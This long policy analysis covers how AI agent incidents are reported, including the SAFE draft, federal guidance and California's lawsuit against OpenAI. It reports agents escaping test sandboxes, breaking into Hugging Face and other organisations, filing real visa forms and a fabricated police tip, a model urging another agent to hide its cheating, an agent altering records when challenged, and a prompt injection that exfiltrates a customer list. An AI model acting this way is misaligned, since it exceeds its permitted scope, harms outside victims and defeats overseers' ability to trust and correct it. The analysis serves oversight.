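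As in California and the EU, a candid report could be used as evidence against the company that sent it, a risk Hoefer also raises. The guidance does not mention legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, so National Law Review advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations. That may keep the findings out of court, but it also gives the company a reason not to send them to NIST.

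Ferguson's two roles make this worse. As chairman of the FTC, he has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments, according to Stan. He also helps lead the Force, which wants prompt reports from the same companies. The Force does not appear to have promised to keep reports from enforcement staff, and an informal promise would be hard to rely on while one person holds both jobs.

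Kupor has said that the Force will not depend on what companies choose to tell it. In an interview on 12 October, reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. An auditor who reads the test logs might find incidents that staff had missed or played down. But reports to the board would not by themselves give the government early warning.

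### The visa forms under the definition

Nobody had told Anthropic's model to submit the real visa form instead of the practice copy, and doing so broke the limit on the task, even if no written rule mentioned the State Department's website. Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident.

The 19 forms from August are probably significant under any sensible reading, though this is less obvious because they did little harm. The agencies apply the word "significant" to the agent's action rather than to the damage, and filing false applications with a government is not trivial.

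The single form from May is harder to classify. If Anthropic had noticed it and judged it insignificant, it would still have been a near miss, because a model that had found the live site once could foreseeably find it again. A report then might have led to a fix before August. However, the guidance did not exist in May, and a reporting channel cannot help if the developer does not notice the event.

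Since the department's systems were intact, the forms probably did not have to be reported to CISA as a cybersecurity incident. If Anthropic had reported them voluntarily, the report would have gone to NIST and the NSA. The advice to notify affected parties also fits awkwardly, because it concerns systems that an agent compromised or exploited, and the model had used a public form much as any applicant would. The Force's looser demand covers the case better than the careful definitions.

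### An agent that obeys a planted instruction

Suppose a developer asks an agent to compare prices on suppliers' websites. An attacker has hidden a command in one of the pages, and the agent follows it and sends the developer's customer list to an outside address. Although the developer never wanted this, the guidance does not count the action as uninstructed, because an adversarial source directed it. The theft is a cybersecurity incident, but it falls outside the definition that NIST and the NSA use for voluntary reports. Any duty to report it comes from other laws, such as state laws on personal data.

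TechRadar calls this exclusion a blind spot. Deployed agents routinely read untrusted pages, and a company whose data leaks may not care whether the agent was hijacked or acted on its own. But the agencies' distinction is useful for research. Developers can make agents harder to hijack by training them to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, though this would not stop an agent that leaves its test environment without being told to. If NIST counted both kinds of incident together, it could not tell which problem was growing.

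The operator may not know the cause at first, so it would be better to accept both kinds of event through the same channel and sort them by cause after someone reads the logs. Michael's system could do this, since it is supposed to cover hacks as well as other problems.

Some cases mix the two causes. For example, the developer's mail system might block the message, and the agent might then break into a colleague's account to send the list. The attacker asked for the list but not for the break-in. To be consistent, the agencies would probably have to treat the break-in as uninstructed, because an operator's goal isn't taken to authorise every means of reaching it. OpenAI had asked its agents to do well on a test, and nobody thinks this was an instruction to attack Hugging Face.

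OpenAI's agents also left notes for one another, which raises the question of whether acting on another agent's note counts as being instructed. The definition refers to "one or more" agents, so the natural reading is that the group caused the incident together. Otherwise, if 700 agents attacked a company, most of them would fall outside the definition because they had followed the others.

### Proposals for a legal duty

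A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. If attempts alone must be reported, the bill would cover many near misses that California and EU law leave out.

The obvious objection is that companies would file too many reports. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in their models to study it, so a company that tests thoroughly would report more of it than a careless one and look more dangerous. Legislators could exempt tests designed to elicit the behaviour, as California does for deception, and let companies report minor events together in a summary. But a loosely written exemption might also cover the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

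A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill's weakness is that it selects companies by their customer rather than by the danger of their models, so a frontier developer that sold little to the military would have no duty to report. A supporter could reply that the government already sets terms for its suppliers, which makes this duty easier to pass and enforce than one for the whole industry. The bill's scope would also depend on the meaning of "security incident". If the term covers only attacks on computer systems, a supplier whose model filed false visa applications would not have to report them.

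Senators are also considering a "duty of care", under which companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One version would let the secretary of commerce ask for evidence of those steps. Companies would not have to volunteer anything, and an official is unlikely to ask about an incident they have never heard of. But this power would be useful alongside a reporting duty, because the company would no longer be the only judge of which events mattered.

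Ortega's proposal for a national-security incident regime goes further by setting the triggers for a report before a model is deployed, requiring notice within 24 hours and requiring the developer to make fixes. A list of triggers could have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when the people who handled the alert did not recognise it as reportable. They would only have had to check whether an agent had gained administrator rights that its task did not require.

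OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised administrator on 5 July. If such a regime had counted that discovery as a trigger and started the clock then, a 24-hour notice would have been due on 6 July, the day before the cyber tests resumed and five days before the break-in. A 72-hour notice would have been due on 8 July, when the agents were already back on the internet. Even the earlier notice might have achieved little by itself. The requirement to fix the problem matters more, because an authority could have insisted on a fix before OpenAI restarted the tests.

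The main difficulty is the phrase "before deployment". If developers had to set their triggers only before a release, no triggers would have existed for the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The regime would therefore have to count internal testing as deployment or require triggers to be set before training begins. A fixed list will also miss behaviour that nobody foresaw, so it would need a general clause for other serious events. Applying that clause would require some of the judgement that the list was meant to remove.

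Reporting in phases would mostly answer the objection that a developer knows very little after 24 hours. Requiring fixes is harder, because some agency must be able to judge whether a fix is adequate. The Force has neither the legal power to order fixes nor the budget to hire people who could check them.

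## The SAFE draft and the dispute over confidentiality

Some technology companies want an exchange that would take confidential reports and have no power to punish the senders. Their proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a draft. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the draft for comment on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

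In California, the EU and the White House, the officials who receive reports can penalise the sender or work closely with someone who can. SAFE would avoid that problem, but it would leave companies with much of the control over what the public learns.

### Who wrote the draft and who has stayed out

According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the first version of the SAFE draft was written by members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Red Hat, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. Hugging Face helped write rules for reporting the kind of attack it had just suffered. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the alliance began on 27 July with about two dozen members and eight days later had more than 120.

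The draft invites participation from AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by August. In October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that all three were still absent, as was Meta. These four companies published the roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that TechRadar counted. Unless they join, SAFE will learn of their incidents mainly from victims, who may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

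It is unclear why they have stayed out. OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance. When asked about OpenAI, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the Linux Foundation was still vetting a queue of hundreds of companies, but he did not say that OpenAI was one of them. He also conceded that some members would always ask whether sharing was best for their own business.

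Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE has no public body comparable to NASA, which runs the aviation reporting system the drafters took as their model. NASA neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. Companies close to the leading AI markets could shape SAFE's exchange around their own concerns even if no single vendor or industry segment controls the findings, as the Linux Foundation recommends. Accascina wants institutions such as the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, to help define the categories before a pilot phase fixes them, but he does not ask for them to see the confidential reports.

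In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as the current request for comments. The alliance has apparently not adopted a final version or begun taking reports since then, so the rules do not yet bind anyone.

### What members would report

Under the draft, as Axios describes it, members would report an incident in which an AI system did any of the following:

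- accessed or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information;
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised.

These are event thresholds, so a break-in would count even if the agent damaged nothing. Members would also report certain near misses, which the rule would have to specify because a loose definition could overwhelm the exchange with reports.

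According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report an incident even if it believed the target was simulated. This rule would cover the breaches of three real organisations during Anthropic's supposedly offline tests. It would also cover an agent that leaks a customer list because of a command hidden in a web page, which the federal definition of a control incident excludes.

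However, the list concerns what AI systems do, so it would probably not cover an engineer who copied model weights. The third item also depends on what the operator suspects. This gives operators a useful incentive to stop an agent at the first doubt, because they then have nothing to report under that item. But an operator who never reads the logs may have no suspicions to report.

### From the first alert to the 90-day update

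The draft sets a separate deadline for each step. The 72-hour limit for telling customers comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the other deadlines come from Axios. The last column applies the deadlines to the Hugging Face break-in, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

| Step | Time allowed | Date for the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | 20 July |
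| Tell customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report | Four business days | 24 July |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 19 August |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 18 October |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and made public statements on 21 and 28 July, so it would arguably have met the first and fourth deadlines. Under the draft, only preliminary facts would have been due by 19 August, and OpenAI's full technical report came a week later.

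The report would stay confidential after 30 days, and the company would publish a separate account, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". These exceptions are reasonable, but a company facing a lawsuit might claim a legal constraint until the case ended, possibly years later. Accascina proposes a stricter rule, under which reports stay confidential but the lessons become public by default. Any exception would have to be narrow, documented, reviewable and temporary. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

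### Other ways for the industry to share

The Frontier Model Forum already includes some of the companies that SAFE lacks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can help one developer fix a weakness that another has found. But an agreement among developers does not entitle a victim such as Hugging Face to be notified, or the public to be told what happened.

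The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Existing centres circulate warnings within a sector, such as banking or health care. An AI centre could warn clinics about attack tools that criminals had written with a model, even if nobody knew which clinics were targets. But the model's developer would first have to tell the centre about the tools.

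SAFE would require more of its members than either arrangement does, because they would have to describe their own failures on a schedule and tell the people affected.

### The case for confidentiality

The first argument for confidentiality is that it encourages people to report mistakes candidly. Accascina once flew into restricted airspace in California because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction. He reported the mistake to NASA, which protected his identity and had no power to punish him. Reporting promptly also gave him limited immunity. The mistake had caused no harm, so without those protections he would have had little reason to report it. At an AI developer, an engineer might similarly need to explain why she advised colleagues to keep a test running after an alert. She is unlikely to write as frankly if her account is meant for a newspaper or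 a prosecutor.

Publication can also help attackers. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software that agents had used to take over an internal service. Publishing the details that day could have exposed other companies running the same software to attack before JFrog fixed the flaw.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping a whole incident secret. An agent's prompts and logs can reveal how a company trains and tests its models, and some of SAFE's members compete with one another. But the fact that an agent entered a hospital's network is not a trade secret, and a company can usually report it without handing over the logs.

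Companies also fear that reports will become evidence in court. A short commentary, TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member had kept for SAFE. It quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A company that followed the draft carefully might therefore give plaintiffs a stronger case than a company that kept few records would.

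The draft has no formal safe harbour. According to Axios, the alliance is relying on security companies' existing habit of sharing threat intelligence. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback". His remark is weak evidence, because the companies most likely to have embarrassing incidents have stayed out. Threat intelligence also usually describes what an outside attacker did, which companies can share much more easily than an account of their own mistakes.

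### The case against it

Victims of a break-in need some information quickly so they can replace passwords, save their logs and check whether the intruder is still there. SAFE would require notice to affected organisations, but those organisations' customers might also need to know, and a confidential report to an exchange would not help them.

Confidentiality also makes it hard to hold anyone to account, since outsiders have to trust both the company and the recipient of its report to act.

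The most serious objection is that companies choose what becomes known. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, which carries a Reuters report, says that OpenAI officials knew their agents had taken over a German wiki but decided not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after outsiders had published them.

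Justin Philip Flores, a reader replying to Accascina's article, sees this as a basic difference from aviation. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without the pilot reporting it, whereas an AI exchange would depend on companies volunteering evidence. He also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI developers the immunity that encourages pilots to report, especially after the incidents of summer 2026. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. It would, but the record could still omit the incidents companies most want to hide.

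### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The allegations are unproven. In the complaint, Bonta makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but may not know at first hand.

The state had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These messages allegedly described only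 selected security incidents, and only in general terms.

OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, more than 50 incidents were missing from the public record, and the public cannot check whether some of them were trivial.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In a statement to the Associated Press, he pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new disclosure framework. He also told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. His quoted remarks do not address the number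 of incidents or the answers to the subpoenas. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold material, such as legal privilege or a dispute over how much the state could demand, and a plaintiff would have little reason to mention them.

At least one detail in the complaint is open to dispute. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's published chronology lists an internal alert on 19 July, the day before the companies connected their investigations.

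Critics of confidentiality can argue that the public learned of the larger number only because the state investigated. But the lawsuit supports the fear that anything a company admits will be used against it. OpenAI's count appeared in a complaint within seven weeks of the subpoena, and Bonta's public statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A lawyer at another developer would probably now be more reluctant to volunteer a total to an enforcement agency.

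The financial risk is harder to judge. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the court might count violations differently, and the state also wants restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to change how the company operates.

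OpenAI was answering compulsory demands from an office that could sue it, so it had strong reason to be cautious. The case therefore does not show how a confidential channel for learning from incidents would have worked. If the allegations are true, they mainly show that voluntary publication left large gaps.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This could include harmless misbehaviour that no security law would cover, such as a model hiding a mistake from its user.

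Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed timeline.

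Allowing more time for a complex investigation is reasonable, but it leaves the cases most likely to have outside victims without a deadline for publication. SAFE's draft would require notice to the affected organisation first and allow the investigation to continue afterwards.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one case, an unreleased model told an agent during training to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating. The oldest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the release. OpenAI warned that the reports were not comprehensive, did not reflect the full range or severity of the cases covered, and were not evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

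The framework improves on the wiki case, when OpenAI had no published criteria for such disclosures, but it still leaves the decision to the company whose conduct is in question. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. If California's figures are right, the framework had not closed the gap after two months, though some of the missing cases could have been under investigation.

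### Compromises and what they leave unsolved

A limited safe harbour would stop officials from using a report against a company that had sent it promptly and honestly. The company would remain liable for the incident, and the state could still prove its case from logs, witnesses or the victim's records. SAFE cannot offer this protection because a private exchange cannot bind a prosecutor. Legislators would also have to decide whether to protect reports in private lawsuits. Companies would still fear being sued without that protection, but it might deprive a hospital of evidence it needed to claim compensation.

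An exception for reckless conduct would make a safe harbour easier to defend, but every exception of this kind gives companies another reason to keep quiet in the most serious cases. OpenAI, for example, restarted its cyber tests two days after finding agents with unauthorised administrator rights, and its lawyers could not have been sure whether a court would call that decision reckless.

Confidentiality could also expire after a fixed period or once the flaw was repaired. Outsiders could then check what the company and the authority had done. However, a company that expects its report to become public in 30 days will probably write it for the public. It might be more candid if the report stayed confidential for a year, but by then the report could concern a model that nobody uses any more.

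Prompt notice to victims is the easiest compromise to defend, because it would help them even if everything else stayed secret. But the developer in the earlier misuse example could not have notified the clinics, because it never learned their names. A developer also cannot expect a victim to keep the notice confidential, as Anthropic found after it told the State Department about the visa applications.

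Another approach is to give different recipients different amounts of detail. The idea comes from *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper by Noam Kolt and colleagues, which proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. After a break-in, for example, the victim could receive the timeline and a list of stolen credentials, and a technical agency the full logs. Other developers could get a description of the control that failed, and the public could learn the date, the kind of event and whether the danger had passed.

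Separate versions of a report for different readers would protect sensitive details without hiding the whole event. But the company would still decide what went into each version, and people who saw only one could not tell what was missing. Someone with access to the complete record, such as an outside auditor, would need to check that the versions were consistent and have permission to raise the alarm if they were not.

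Whistleblowers could provide some of that check because they don't depend on what managers choose to send. Under OpenAI's framework, an employee can flag a case, but the company's leaders decide what happens next. If the leaders reject the case, the employee needs a protected way to take it to an authority. SB 53 protects covered employees who report violations of the act or catastrophic dangers, but the takeover of a dormant wiki might not fall into either category.

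Employees may also see too little to know they should report. Legal protection would not have helped the OpenAI staff who handled the June alert, because they had not recognised the danger.

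## Report forms, logs and evidence

A developer cannot report an event that left no trace in its records or that its staff never looked for. When staff do find an event, they have to describe it on a form, and the authority may never learn facts that the form has no field for. Much of what officials can learn therefore depends on logs and forms, even before anyone applies a legal threshold.

### Incidents found in old transcripts

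Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins at three organisations by searching old transcripts. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS News. It found one incident for every 47,000 runs. None of the three organisations had detected the break-ins (Fortune, 2026), so probably nobody would have known about them if Anthropic had deleted the transcripts.

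A wider search found a fourth case, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed this in September, at least seven months later.

Many companies would no longer have had the record. The EU AI Act's logging rules require logs to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that this period may end before anyone recognises a slow attack. A developer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the January transcript by the end of July. US federal agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, which would have been enough. But Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing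 Clarity For Private Sector* notes that this May 2026 rule doesn't bind private companies and that it shortened the earlier periods of 12 and 18 months.

The victim's evidence may disappear even sooner, since many organisations delete their logs after 90 days.

Old logs can also be useless. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the agency's reasons: the data may arrive too late, lack important details, have unreliable timestamps or survive only as summaries. For example, a summary might show that an agent made 4,000 web requests overnight, but not that one of them opened a file on a university's server.

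### Incidents that investigators cannot repeat

Engineers often investigate a software fault by reproducing it. This is harder with AI because a model may behave differently under similar conditions. The problem came up at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, which the agency later summarised in its Internal Report 8621.

According to ExecutiveGov, the report also found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss a planted instruction or an agent's unauthorised action. Participants recommended also recording activity in the model's reasoning. They wanted common report formats, and contracts that require suppliers to preserve evidence and give notice of incidents, since a supplier may hold records that the affected organisation needs.

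If a report form has no field for who ran the test environment, the authority could receive reports from two companies without noticing that their incidents had a common cause. Meta said that one of its models, told to hack a fictitious company, had broken into a real one with a website of the same name. It blamed Irregular, a contractor, for wrongly giving the model internet access, and Anthropic attributed its first three cases to the same misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

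Investigators can experiment with a saved transcript even when they can't repeat the incident. Anthropic edited one to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary. The evidence is limited to one transcript, analyzed by the model's own developer, but Anthropic published the transcript so that others could test it.

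Investigators may also need the model itself. A model in training keeps changing, so the version that caused an incident may be gone within days unless somebody saves it. October's federal guidance advises operators to preserve weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It also advises them to check that logging works before they restart any agents.

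Saving everything creates a privacy problem because prompts and records of an agent's actions can contain customers' secrets. The workshop identified this problem but did not resolve it. NIST plans to examine how logging should change and may update its log-management guide, which Mondaq says has had no meaningful update in two decades. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines.

### What a report on an agent must contain

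*Beyond Predictable Paths* offers the most detailed answer so far. Its two editorial authors drew on 23 experts from universities and industry. They argue that a report on a simpler AI system may need only one input and one output, whereas an agent reaches the harmful result through a series of decisions, each of which may look innocent. Their list has 17 elements in three groups:

- **The agent's path:** its messages and reasoning, the data it read and changed, where the data came from, and how much autonomy it had.
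- **Its capabilities:** its tools, its actions on the operating system, the identity and credentials it used, the limits of trust between components, and who delegated the task.
- **Other agents:** how developers arranged them, which ones took part, how they coordinated and what they told one another.

Several elements come in pairs, one for the design and one for what happened. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents were designed to be isolated from one another but were exchanging messages. A report that described only the design would have omitted this, the most important fact.

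Logs also have to be intelligible. If a log records only where on a page an agent clicked, a reader can't tell that it pressed "submit". Pustozerova and colleagues call this problem the semantic gap. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The clicks alone would show the mistake but not the reason for it.

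The list is preliminary, and its designers have not decided which elements should be compulsory. They wrote it mainly for attacks on agents, but suggest that the part describing the agent could also be used for cases like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The list is almost entirely technical, whereas Sidhu and colleagues also want records of approvals, known risks and escalation. In June 2026, OpenAI's logs could show agents scanning its network, but only these organisational records could explain why the on-call staff let the test continue.

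Some of the evidence may be false. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When somebody challenged its actions, the agent modified earlier records, according to KRDO. The Institute had noticed the incident through general monitoring of network traffic, Scientific American reported. Logs of this kind are most useful if the agent cannot change them, so Pustozerova and colleagues recommend tamper-proof storage for much of the record.

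### Reporting instruments compared

Reporting instruments differ in purpose. California's act sets the minimum contents of a report to the state. The European Commission's draft template accompanies its guidance on Article 73, which requires incident reports for high-risk systems. The Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, offers a common framework that any country can adopt. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs a site for sharing information about AI incidents.

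| Instrument | Near miss | Model under internal test | Agent's actions over time | Unknown cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's required items | Only some kinds of deception | Yes, there is a specific question | Only in the free description | Yes, if the reporter can still explain why the event qualifies |
| EU Code's required contents | Only as background to a serious incident | Disputed for unreleased models | Yes, as a chain of events | Yes, the provider says what it doesn't know |
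| OECD framework's definition | No, it requires harm | Yes, it covers development | Yes, it covers a series of events | Probably, if the link to an AI system is clear |

The Commission's template is poorly suited to reporting near misses because Article 73 applies only once harm has occurred. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker could take over an agent without triggering Article 73. They also say that MITRE's work covers AI systems but not the specific features of agents. A user could presumably describe an agent's actions in words, but other developers would struggle to compare many such descriptions.

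California's list includes the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, although the 15-day reporting period starts at discovery. Unless the state's portal requires more than the act does, officials can't tell from a report whether it is late. Reporters must also explain why an event qualifies, which discourages voluntary reports of lesser events. New York will probably have the same difficulty, since Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version of its RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

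The act allows California to designate federal rules or guidance with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, according to Counsel Stack. That could eventually spare developers from filling in two forms, though October's voluntary federal guidance may not be strict enough.

A report form should have a separate field for an unknown cause, because the cause may stay unknown for a long time. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after the UK tests, researchers could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If a form had required them to give a cause, they would have had to guess. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, hosts a classification scheme that marks each entry as "known" or "potential". With these labels,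 an official could update an entry without treating the first report as wrong.

### Fine and coarse categories

Free-text descriptions are hard to count and can reveal secrets, so Pustozerova and colleagues propose that standardised reports use categories instead. But narrow categories can identify the reporter. If an agency sorted 30 reports by five kinds of model, ten kinds of victim and six causes, there would be 300 possible combinations. Many of the reports would probably be the only one with their combination, and a competitor could often guess who had sent them.

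Coarse categories help conceal who made a report, but they may also remove the details others could learn from. The category "AI system supplied false information" would cover both the Philadelphia tip and a chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours for a museum. Nobody reading the totals would learn that a developer had run a model on random web pages without forbidding it to submit forms.

Publishing only totals doesn't fully protect individual reports. A company that had filed nine of the ten reports in a category could subtract its own and learn about the tenth. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could submit carefully crafted reports for this purpose. They suggest different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing an incident and for court cases. De-identification, as in aviation reporting, would similarly let the recipient see the lesson before deciding what to hide.

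METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* can be more specific because it catalogues cases already documented. It scores 44 of them by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and how much it tried to conceal. Twenty-five involve both. A developer would learn more about an agent's behaviour from these scores than from a category of harm, but scoring an incident requires enough evidence to judge what the agent knew.

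### Tracing an agent to its developer

A victim that notices an incident first usually cannot stop the agent at the source. Only the developer can do that, and it may not know that anything is wrong. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible four days after Hugging Face's public announcement. During those four days, neither the police nor any regulator could have told OpenAI to preserve its logs, because nobody knew it was the company responsible.

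Outsiders often have to guess whose agents caused an incident. The research lab Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. If agents use stolen credentials, the victim's logs may even show an innocent customer as the source.

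A form for victims should ask for details that a developer can match with its records, such as network addresses, account names, copies of messages and exact times with the time zone. The Philadelphia tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. If that is local time, a server that logs in UTC would have dated it 19 July, and a search of the server's records for 18 July would miss it.

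The October guidance recommends that developers set up channels for incoming reports, as National Law Review notes. But a victim that doesn't know which developer's agent it saw would have to write to every developer. It would be easier to send one confidential report to an authority that could ask all the developers to search their logs.

### The Philadelphia tip on two forms

Anthropic's model sent the false homicide tip while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The table below records the case under California's four required items and the elements from *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Most of the details about the model come from Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

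| Fact | California's required items | Elements for agents |
|---|---|---|
| The model sent the tip on 18 July | Date of the incident | No separate element, though logs normally include times |
| Anthropic discovered it on 28 September | No item | No element |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 was under test | Internal use: probably yes | Agent identity, partly |
| Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms | Only if the description includes it | Autonomy allowed by design; trust boundaries |
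| It invented a sighting near a street named on the page | Description | Data read and written; messages |
| It seemed to be creating example content, not trying to deceive | Only if the description includes it | Reasoning, which others could check |
| A spam filter stopped the tip | Only if the description includes it | No element |
| Why the event is reportable | Required, but there is no convincing answer | Not asked |

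California's form fails at the last row. The tip injured nobody, and the model did not deceive its developer. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's cheaper models, so its training may not have used enough computing power for it to count as a frontier model. Anthropic could still describe the case on the form, but would have to claim that the event met a definition it plainly did not meet.

The elements for agents record the gap in the instructions, which is what another developer would most want to know. However, they leave out the victim, the harm and the delay. The delay was the police department's main complaint. After discovering the tip, Anthropic took another nine days, until 7 October, to report it, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). Pustozerova and colleagues intend their list as an addition to existing forms, so using both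 would recover most of the missing information.

Anthropic could not have given a full account on either form on 7 October, because it could not yet have known whether detectives had acted on the message. The police found the message in their spam folder only after meeting the company the next day.

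## Confidential reporting by individuals in aviation and hospitals

The aviation reporting system that SAFE's drafters took as their model grew out of an airline crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles northwest of the airport. All 85 passengers and 7 crew died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents. Its report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975), gives the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that minimum altitude applied. They had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control.

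The investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* reports that this airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told other airlines. The airline was not hiding the incident, but it did not normally talk to TWA's pilots.

### Why the regulator gave the system to NASA

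The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started its own reporting programme in spring 1975, but pilots would be reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, a US pilots' association, the FAA turned to NASA because its own "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme.

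NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976 and has run it ever since, while the FAA funds it and grants reporters legal protection. Wei and Heim call it the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator. They also point out that a regulator may not want to ask for reports that could make it look bad. The FAA had this problem because it employs air traffic controllers as well as regulating pilots, so a pilot's report about a confusing clearance may partly be a complaint about the FAA.

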